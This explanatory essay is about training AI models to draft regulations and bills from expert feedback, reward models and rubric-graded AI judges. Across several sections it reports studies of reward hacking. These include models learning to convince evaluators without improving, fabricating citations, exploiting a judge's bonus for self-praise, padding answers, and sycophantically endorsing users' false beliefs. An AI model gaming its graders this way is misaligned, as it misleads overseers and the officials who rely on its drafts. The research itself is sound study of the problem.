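The scoring errors described so far do limited harm in training because they are unrelated to what the model wrote. They push its parameters in random directions, and over many drafts the pushes roughly cancel out. But if experts tend to overrate confident, well-organized writing, their errors consistently favor that style, and the model can learn to produce it.

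Suppose training teaches the model a style that earns 2 extra points on every draft. A draft that scores 2 now has an expected quality of 0, because style accounts for the whole score. The outcome is worse if the style also lowers quality. For example, the model might make the leak rule read more smoothly by leaving out awkward exceptions, losing half a point of true quality for each point gained for style. The score would still rise by half a point for each point of style, so training would keep reinforcing the omissions while the drafts got worse. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without raising the quality it stands for.

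In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher gives reasons to expect this problem in rulemaking. He explains that a model's text tends to be plausible, but its plausibility is only loosely related to its accuracy. The polish may also lead readers to trust a draft without thinking it through. He adds that models tend to go along with users, and will probably produce a weak but presentable argument if someone hints at the conclusion they want. An official who asked for a justification of the 24-hour limit would probably get one whether or not the evidence supported it.

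Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once, because differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty. That should help with accidental errors, but it would do much less about a habit learned in training, which would show up in every answer.

Ascher ran no tests, but *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers some direct evidence. The researchers had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, although the models could search earlier cases and the human candidates could not. The examiners still found the models' style and language exceptionally good. Newer models would probably do better on the law, but the result shows that a model can write very well while applying the law very badly.

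Averaging separate marks can hide the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) proposes marking contract clauses on nine aspects of legal quality and basing the result on the most severe defect. If a draft of the leak rule got zero on one aspect because it left out the 50-mile exemption, and full marks on the other eight, it would average 89% but fail under this method.

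### Is most drafting technical anyway?

Supporters of AI drafting could reply that policy choices are a small part of the work. The presenter at the DOT demonstration that ProPublica described thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of it. Most rules are also fairly routine. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) reports that US agencies published 234 final rules in October 2026, and that the Federal Register marked only 12 of them as significant. One rule completed that month set up a security zone in Los Angeles Harbor and contained a single duty, the same one as in the proposal.

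*Policy and the drafter* (Dauda, 2018) traces the idea that drafters deal only with form to Lord Thring, an influential Victorian drafter, and calls it a myth. But software developers work with a similar division. They test whether a program does what the customer asked for, and the customer decides whether it was worth asking for. By the same standard, developers could score a regulation on how well it carries out the official's instructions, without needing to know whether 24 hours was the best deadline.

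A program can check much of the leak rule. If the official asked for 24 hours and 50 miles, the program can find both numbers in the draft and confirm that the cross-references lead to the right paragraphs. A model that reliably got these details right would be useful, because small mistakes like PHMSA's mismatched thresholds can change who has to do what.

The official's instructions are incomplete. They don't cover when the 24 hours begin, whether leased pipeline counts towards the 50 miles, or what happens to an operator that ignores the rule. In *Legislative drafting*, a drafter responds to eight short paragraphs of instructions with a 22-point note. A few points are only about wording, such as a preference for "drink" over "beverage", but most are questions about what the department wants. *Legislative drafting*, which was written by drafters, describes this testing of the policy as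 a bigger part of their job than finding the right words. They invented the example to make that point, so real instructions may raise fewer questions. But Deb (2024), in *The language of laws*, also describes drafting as a dialogue, in which the instructions for a bill are sometimes settled only as the final draft is being prepared. Until then, a program has no complete set of instructions to check a draft against.

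Leahey's figures don't show that routine rules involve no policy choices. PHMSA classed its property damage proposal as not significant, yet companies and safety groups disagreed about what it should require.

So the 80% to 90% estimate could be right about the number of words but misleading about the work. Gemini could write nearly all of the leak rule, and the few remaining words might include both numbers and when the time limit begins. If the instructions don't supply those words, a model will tend to fill the gap with whatever is common in its training data. Ascher notes that past writing about a policy problem may shape what a model writes about it now. Developers who score only finished drafts would be training a model to guess the missing words, whereas a human drafter who noticed the gap would ask the official.

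## What can expert reviewers teach a model?

A drafting lawyer who noticed that the leak rule gives no starting point for its 24 hours could rewrite the paragraph, choose a rival draft that includes one, give the draft a low mark for clarity, or write a note explaining the gap. These responses take different amounts of time and give developers different kinds of training data.

A correction teaches the most about wording. If the lawyer changes "within 24 hours" to "within 24 hours after discovering the leak", developers can train a model to produce the corrected text from the original instruction. But the correction leaves out the lawyer's reasons, so the model may learn that reporting periods start at discovery, when the better lesson was to ask the official when the period should start.

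Marks are easier to collect than written comments, but they don't show where the fault is. For *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) asked 50 advanced law students to rate work by five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and by a lawyer with one year's experience. The students marked each piece from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, and rated the models' legal drafting about as high as the lawyer's or higher. They also explained their marks in writing, and one student pointed out that a model had invented evidence of a complaint on a hotel's website. That comment identifies the false statement, whereas a low mark for accuracy would have lowered the reward for the whole document, including the parts that were right.

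*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a study of video captions, argues that a useful written criticism has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. In the study, a model revises captions using annotators' criticisms, so a vague comment tends to produce a poor revision. For the leak rule, "Ask the agency whether the 24 hours run from the leak or from its discovery" would teach the model what to do, while "the time limit is unclear" would be too vague.

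### How a model learns from choices

Choosing the better of two drafts is much quicker than rewriting one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every draft a score. They then train the drafting model to earn high scores. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the chance that an expert prefers draft A to draft B:

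P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that experts will choose A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%.

Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the experts' choices. Suppose it scores draft A one point below draft B, which implies a 27% chance that an expert will pick A. If the expert does pick A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The adjustment is proportional to the shortfall from 100%, which is 73% here. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the adjustment would have been much smaller.

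The reward model predicts which draft an expert will prefer using only the gap between the drafts' scores, so adding 10 points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. It can therefore learn that one version of the leak rule is better than another without learning whether either is lawful. An expert who sees two unlawful drafts still has to pick one, unless the developers offer a "neither" option.

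People's choices can also be less firm than the formula assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers missed 91% of these swaps and often justified the answer they had rejected. They had no expertise in the subjects and little reason to care, so a pipeline lawyer would probably notice more of the swaps.

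Wu also trained reward models on data after deliberately reversing some of the choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the problem. When half were reversed, letting the reward model pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. Mistakes about closely matched pairs did far more damage than mistakes about easy ones. Two competent drafts of a regulation will often be closely matched, so developers should have several experts judge the same pair, and have each expert judge some pairs twice.

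### When experts disagree about policy

The formula gives each draft a single score, which makes little sense if experts want different things from the rule. Wu cites research that found systematic, not just random, disagreement in more than 30% of the examples examined.

Suppose draft A of the leak rule sets a 24-hour deadline and draft B sets a 48-hour one. B is also written more clearly, which every expert values at 1 point. On a panel of experts, 70% value the shorter deadline at 3 points, and the other 30% value the longer one at 3 points. The first group therefore sees A as 2 points better and picks it 88% of the time. The second group sees A as 4 points worse and picks it 2% of the time. Overall, the panel picks A in about 62% of comparisons.

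A reward model trained on those choices would score A, the less clear draft, half a point above B, and the score wouldn't show that the experts had based their choices on the deadline. Training a drafting model on that score would push it towards 24 hours every time, even though nearly a third of the panel strongly objected. If the panel had been evenly split on the deadline, the reward model would have learned almost nothing about it, just as if the experts had no preference.

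Developers can avoid much of this by comparing drafts that make the same policy choices. If both drafts had a 24-hour deadline, the panel would choose the clearer one 73% of the time, and the reward model would recover the correct gap of 1 point. This works only if somebody has already identified the policy choices, including any that are missing from the instructions. Where that isn't possible, developers could keep a separate score for each group of experts, so the disagreement at least remains visible.

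### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

The lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives already try to separate drafting from policy. Warren Burke, who heads the Office of the Legislative Counsel, told a House subcommittee that the office aims for a "clear, faithful, and coherent" expression of whatever policy its clients want (Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Those clients now send the office a growing amount of AI-written text.

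In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that the office was struggling to keep up. His story drew on interviews with eight current and former officials, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spent more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than drafting it from scratch would take. Four congressional staffers said drafting with AI was becoming routine.

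The officials described three kinds of error. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI has trouble telling whether a sum of money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". For a person taxed at 22%, a $1,000 credit cuts the tax bill by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction cuts it by $220. An exclusion keeps the money out of taxable income, and a grant can reach people who owe no tax. A bill that uses the wrong one may read well but help people it wasn't meant to help.

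Definitions also caused problems. If a bill defines "state" as the 50 states, it can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal program. The third problem was incorrect references to existing statutes, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared to putting thousands of bugs into the legal system. A program could find many of these references, but the tax error is harder to find because the drafter has to know what the member of Congress wanted.

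Drafters used to ask about the policy before they wrote anything. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, would question committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity*. The House tax committee began requiring legislative text earlier in the process in the mid-1990s, so the habit of writing first predates AI drafting. Hussey's questions would be good training data for a model that needs to learn when to ask, but a set of corrected bills would not include them.

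Burke reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), although members introduced only 10,564 bills. In March 2026 testimony described by The Next Web, Burke said the office had 78 attorneys, 59% more than in the 116th Congress. Their average experience had fallen by 22% over the same period, and 58% had served for less than ten years. Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

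These figures don't measure how long it takes to fix an AI draft. The claim about that comes from one anonymous adviser, and nobody seems to have timed the work. Over the first 13 months of the current Congress, the office received 23,239 requests, 5.7% more than in the same part of the previous Congress. The 72% rise that Politico also cited covered only the first 60 days. If the burden has grown sharply, the cause is more likely to be longer or worse drafts than the number of requests. Burke said that text from outside the office often takes much longer to revise whether a person or a computer wrote it, so some of the extra work may have little to do with AI.

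Politico found no bill voted on in either chamber that AI had written entirely. Representative Luna said her office used Claude to summarize her amendment to the defense bill, not to write it, which is a more limited use than some accounts suggested. House guidance forbids using AI to finalize legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and no one could name anyone who had been disciplined for breaking them.

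### Could the office's corrections train a model?

The office seems to have ideal training data. Burke's 2025 testimony describes an upgraded document system that keeps clients' emails with the drafts. For an AI-written bill, the file could contain the client's instructions, the AI's text and an expert's corrected version. Few other collections of legal drafting would have all three, and this one grows by thousands of drafts a year.

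Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Federal law requires the office to maintain an attorney-client relationship in its communications with members and committees. A member might ask for a bill, drop it and never want anyone to know. Developers would therefore need members' consent to use their files. Removing names would not be enough, because the text of an unusual bill can identify its sponsor. Running the model on the House's own computers would keep outsiders away from the data, but the model could still repeat part of one member's abandoned bill in a draft for another.

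Developers would also need to sort the corrections. Ballou (2024), in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, insisted that any new drafting system must allow only changes that the member or committee has authorized. So some changes in the files will fix bad drafting, and others will reflect a client's change of policy. A model trained on both without labels would learn to alter policies it had been told to carry out. The office also has a "formatting only" service for clients who don't want legal review. Developers would have to leave those bills out, or the model would learn to treat the mistakes in them as text an expert had approved.

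The attorneys don't have time to add labels. New attorneys serve a two-year apprenticeship, typically with two senior colleagues as trainers, and Burke calls this a "training bottleneck" because the trainers are also the experts who draft the bills. Teaching a model would take time away from training new attorneys. A more practical start would be to pay retired drafters to correct AI drafts written from invented instructions. The drafts would be less realistic, but they wouldn't involve confidential bills, and the drafters could write down the reason for every change.

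Developers could also use public records, comparing a bill as introduced with the version a committee approved. But committees change bills both to fix drafting problems and to reach political bargains, and nothing in the text shows which changes were made for which reason.

### Do experts notice errors in fluent text?

Training on expert feedback assumes that the experts find the errors. Time pressure alone can prevent this, even when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against people who did not respond to the lawsuit. The audit found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, reduced the amount in another 10% because of inconsistencies, and required corrections first in 32%. The court's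 attorneys spent an average of about four minutes on each case, while the researchers' trained assistants spent about 14.

Fluent writing makes faults harder for expert reviewers to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* describes AI rulings from the Polish exam for judges of public contract disputes. The expert jury at first thought the rulings were legally valid, but on closer reading it found faults, including references to statutes that don't exist. A developer who had collected only first impressions would have rewarded those rulings.

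Experts don't always read closely. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested a system that answers scholarly questions, and only one checked its citations before something had gone wrong. The others found false citations by accident. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Preambles to regulations are long, formal and full of citations even when their reasoning is poor.

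Missing material is harder still to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors in a legal document, such as a misquoted source, from omissions, such as a controlling court decision the drafter overlooked. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but has to repeat the research to find a missing decision because nothing on the page points to it. If the leak rule left out an exemption that the statute requires, a lawyer could read the whole draft and still approve it.

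These oversights can build up in training. In 2024 Wen and colleagues showed that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it better at the task. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in their study, perceived performance rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. The models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed.

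*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the same training made the model use more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. A preamble with those faults could please the official who asked for it but fail in court.

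*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested how often models fabricate citations, using 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had been trained further. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in most of the base models, and the two groups differed by 42 to 48 percentage points. Naboulsi also built a simple reward model that used surface features of the citations but had no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.

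Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The trained models may just have been following the instruction to provide citations, and fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, though the study had predicted it would. To find out, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication changed with it. Developers of a drafting model have good reason to verify citations before experts compare the drafts, whichever explanation is right.

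Experts can also reward a model for agreeing with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures sycophancy as the share of responses that endorse a false belief signaled in the user's prompt. An official might ask for a rule, wrongly assuming that the statute allows it. If the reviewers share that assumption, they will probably prefer a confident draft to one that raises the problem.

### Can AI critics help the reviewers?

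Reviewers can use AI too. A model can compare every cross-reference in a long rule, a task that tires people, and recent experiments show that this kind of help can work.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements and shows the passage in the court file that supports each finding. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those working alone. The gains were largest where students had to search through many documents, with up to 62% fewer errors. Of the experiments, this one is the most similar to reviewing a regulation, but its questions had definite answers, such as whether a creditor had sued within four years. Nobody has shown a similar gain for judging whether an agency's reasons are adequate.

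The way an assistant presents its findings affects how accurate a review is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. Giving people only those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found.

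Showing the raters the AI's verdict, confidence or explanation led them to trust the AI too much. Showing them evidence stopped helping as they gained practice, and some other forms of help began to make them worse at the task. These raters were online workers with no special training in checking facts. Experienced drafters might be more like the practised raters than the new ones, and so might gain less from an assistant.

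It can be hard to tell whether an AI critic has helped reviewers or just persuaded them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-made video advertisements, reviewers who couldn't see the AI's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. When the findings were on screen, the majority marked 58%. The AI may have pointed out real faults that people had missed, or people may have accepted its opinion. In a trial with only four reviewers, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found that ratings based on a shared AI critique were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers of the paper being rated had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A developer could mistake that agreement for a clearer signal, when the critique may have hidden a real difference of opinion.

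Using several AI critics doesn't fully restore the variety. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 points from reviews of papers in Nature journals. The AI reviewers scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence. But the AI reviewers' points overlapped far more than the human reviewers' points, so adding a second AI would reveal fewer new problems than adding a second person.

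False alarms also take up experts' time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI could detect errors planted in legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same cases, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but an office as busy as the legislative counsel's would need to know the false alarm rate before relying on one.

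Developers can reduce the risk of over-reliance by having experts record a verdict before they see any AI findings. Jain and colleagues note that this approach has worked in earlier research. The assistant could then show the relevant passages and let the expert revise the verdict. Keeping both verdicts would show how often the AI changed an expert's mind, and another expert could check whether a sample of those changes were improvements.

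## Can written checklists and AI judges replace experts?

A model writes far too many drafts in training for experts to mark them all. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question on each of five passes, or about a million answers in total. An expert who spent four minutes on each answer would need more than 30 years of full-time work.

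Experts can get around this by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, then applies the rubric to every draft.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

For the leak rule, training with a rubric would work like this:

1. Experts write criteria for the official's instruction and give each one a weight. Faults get negative weights.
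2. The drafting model writes several drafts without seeing the rubric.
3. The AI judge reads each draft and marks every criterion as met or unmet.
4. A program combines the marks into one reward for each draft, which training then uses in the usual way.

Mahmoud and colleagues give this formula for the reward:

*R* = (Σ₊ *w* × *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| × (1 − *g*)) ÷ Σ |*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, and the second covers those with negative weights, where a draft earns points for avoiding a fault.

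Suppose a draft of the leak rule cites the right legal authority and states an effective date, but doesn't define "operator" and adds an unrequested exemption for leaks on leased pipeline.

| Criterion | Weight | Points earned | Points if the judge misses the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the right legal authority | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defines "operator" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| States an effective date | 2 | 2 | 2 |
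| Adds an exemption that the instructions don't mention | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 14 | | 7 | 11 |

The draft should score 7/14, or 0.50. If the judge misses the exemption, the draft scores 11/14, or 0.79, the same as an otherwise identical draft without the exemption. Training would then reward both drafts equally, even though only the one without the exemption followed the instructions.

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, the weights can favor the wrong draft. A draft that meets all three positive criteria but adds the exemption earns 10/14. A draft that cites the authority and adds nothing, but leaves out the definition and the date, earns 9/14. Most officials would probably prefer the second draft, since they could fill the gaps but might never notice the exemption.

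To prevent this kind of trade, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels some criteria as essential and sets the reward to zero if an answer clearly fails any of them. Any draft with the extra exemption would then earn zero. But if every draft failed an essential criterion, all would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from that instruction.

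Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) count penalties differently in *Autorubric*. They subtract penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights alone, so the example draft scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.30. A blank page scores 0 under their formula but 4/14 under the one above, which gives it credit for containing no unwanted exemption. The two formulas rank drafts of the same rule in the same order, except that Rao and Callison-Burch raise any negative score to 0, so a bad draft and a worse one can both score 0.

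### What rubrics gained in medicine and science

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric training on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. A small model then trained on the questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging its answers.

The best rubric method did better than training on the judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A rise from 50% to 53.5%, for example, would be a relative gain of 7%.

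In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the researchers compared several sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from giving the judge a good answer to compare with. An agency's past rules could serve as reference answers for a drafting model, although many were written to follow different instructions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response was concise, worked less well than a separate rubric for each question. So a single checklist for "a good regulation" would probably make a poor reward.

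GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain could come from learning to write what that model rates highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because its questions have known correct answers. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of using the weighted total.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

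Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the improvement from rubric training is real. In both medicine and science, they trained a small model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers used these scores only for evaluation, so the small model could not learn to write answers that these three models would favor.

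Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share of that credit that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

The weak judge had looked much better before training, when it agreed with the outside judges on 83% of the medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones, because it covers all criteria and they cover only new credit. But the rise in the judge's error rate during training would be expected if the model was learning to produce the kinds of answer that the judge wrongly accepted. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary drafts could therefore badly underestimate its later error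 rate.

The outside judges make mistakes too. Measured against human experts' marks, they scored about 80 out of 100 on a version of F1, compared with about 75 for the weak judge. HealthBench still gives some independent support. The medical model trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own score did not show this decline.

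The researchers used AI models to sort 53,447 wrong credits and found three types of mistake. The table shows what each could look like in the leak rule.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | States the 24-hour deadline and the event that starts it | Only the deadline |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | Defines "operator" | The word "operator", used as if its meaning were obvious |
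| Accepting something related but different | 29% | Cites the section that lets the agency require leak reports | A section of the same statute about inspecting pipes |

The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but the mix of types was almost the same. Experts could make partial credit less likely by splitting the deadline and its starting point into two criteria. A lawyer would still need to check for the wrong citation, because the section it names exists.

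AI judges also have preferences that appear in no rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model exploits such preferences by giving a judge artificial ones, such as a bonus for self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. After medical training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without any bonus. In a preamble, self-praise might be a sentence stating that the agency had carefully weighed every reasonable alternative.

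The model tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. This is worrying for regulations because good rules tend to be formal and full of cross-references. If a judge rewards those features for their own sake, a drafting model could find that bonus early.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the one trained with the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

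The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers nearly tripled in length.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The largest improvement was on criteria that asked for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer. Similarly, a preamble could earn easy points with a stock sentence saying that the agency considered small businesses. But the researchers found only a correlation and did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

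The formula allows negative weights, but every weight in the training data was positive. The experiment therefore can't show how well a penalty like the −4 for an extra exemption would work.

Such penalties are also harder to write, because a lawyer who can list what the leak rule must contain still can't list every exemption a model might invent. A single criterion could penalize any exemption that isn't in the instructions, but to apply it, the judge would have to recognize every exemption in the draft, including one disguised as a narrow definition of "leak".

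### Can an AI judge mark legal writing?

These training experiments covered medicine and science, not law. Most of the evidence on law comes from studies that compare AI judges' scores with lawyers' scores but don't train a model on either.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a study of the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board, reports the most worrying comparison. Three models each wrote a judgment in the same case, and the official examiners and GPT-4o each scored the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had a correct legal analysis of the case and criteria drawn from the examiners' documents.

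| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark | AI judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o's scores differed most from the examiners' on the use of legal provisions. It gave each of the three judgments 28 points out of 30, where the examiners gave zero. All three also contained errors serious enough to fail a candidate regardless of the total score.

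If developers used these marks in training, the general leniency would do little harm, because the training formula subtracts the average reward. The loss of contrast would matter more, since the examiners separated the best and worst judgments by 29 points, while GPT-4o separated them by 5 and ranked the wrong one first. The leniency would be a serious problem if someone used the marks to decide whether a draft is good enough to use.

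Three texts and one judge from 2024 are limited evidence, and newer judges have done far better with narrower criteria. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three AI judges with three attorneys on 341 yes-or-no criteria. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judges scored between 0.71 and 0.73 against the attorneys' majority verdict, while agreement among the attorneys was 0.64. GPT-5.4, the judge chosen for the benchmark, had a false positive rate of 5.6%.

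Nagl (2026) cautions in *SoK*, a review of research on marking legal answers, that the comparison between the AI judges and the attorneys isn't like for like. Results were also a little weaker in *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, where an AI judge agreed with experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59.

A task-specific rubric seems to help AI judges a great deal. Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 mark 205 scripts from four US law school exams. According to *GradeLegal* (2026), the correlation with the professors' marks reached 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without one. Older models that marked German criminal law answers without a rubric or sample solution had correlations near zero.

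Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric is the most effective way to bring AI marks closer to human ones. But close agreement with one expert may not mean much where experts disagree. On a German practice exam marked out of 18, 15 or 16 people marked each script, and their highest and lowest marks were 6.47 points apart on average.

There is also evidence against rubrics. In JudgmentBench, which Nagl describes, practising attorneys evaluated legal answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, but when they scored answers with a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. For GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric.

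This test probably makes comparison in pairs look better than it is, because the researchers had prompted a model to make answers better or worse in every respect. Real drafts often differ in one important detail, which a rubric can include but a judge forming an overall impression may miss. Still, developers would be wise to have experts compare some pairs of drafts to check the rubric's ranking.

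A drafting model also raises a problem that student exams don't, because the judge would be marking AI-written text. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal case solutions, tested statistically whether an AI judge could stand in for an expert. The judge passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on those written by AI. Its correlation with the expert on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for the human-written solutions to 0.62 for the AI-written ones.

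According to Nagl, no study has tested whether AI judges give credit for a sound legal answer that differs from the expected one. For example, a draft of the leak rule could define "operator" by citing a definition already in the agency's regulations. That may be better drafting than writing a new definition, but an AI judge checking for a sentence that begins "Operator means" might mark the definition as missing.

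### Which remedies help?

A stronger judge brings the largest improvement in the experiments. The one used by Mahmoud and colleagues cut the loss of overall quality on the seven-point scale from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science, and from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine. The main drawback is price. In a similar experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a stronger judge that cost at least 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for occasional checks.

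Developers can save money and avoid some mistakes by giving the AI judge less to do. In Yu and colleagues' method, a model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two values. For the leak rule, this would check details such as the 24-hour deadline and leave the rest to the AI judge. The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests of questions about images, but the gain may not be the same for legal text.

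A model can more easily exploit a rubric criterion that earns points at every training step. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. In science, their largest model's score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria kept, and 16.4 points with half removed. In medicine, the benefit was only one or two points. Peak scores changed little, so the method mostly limits the damage from training for too long.

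Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria both require a definition of "operator" and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears at only a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

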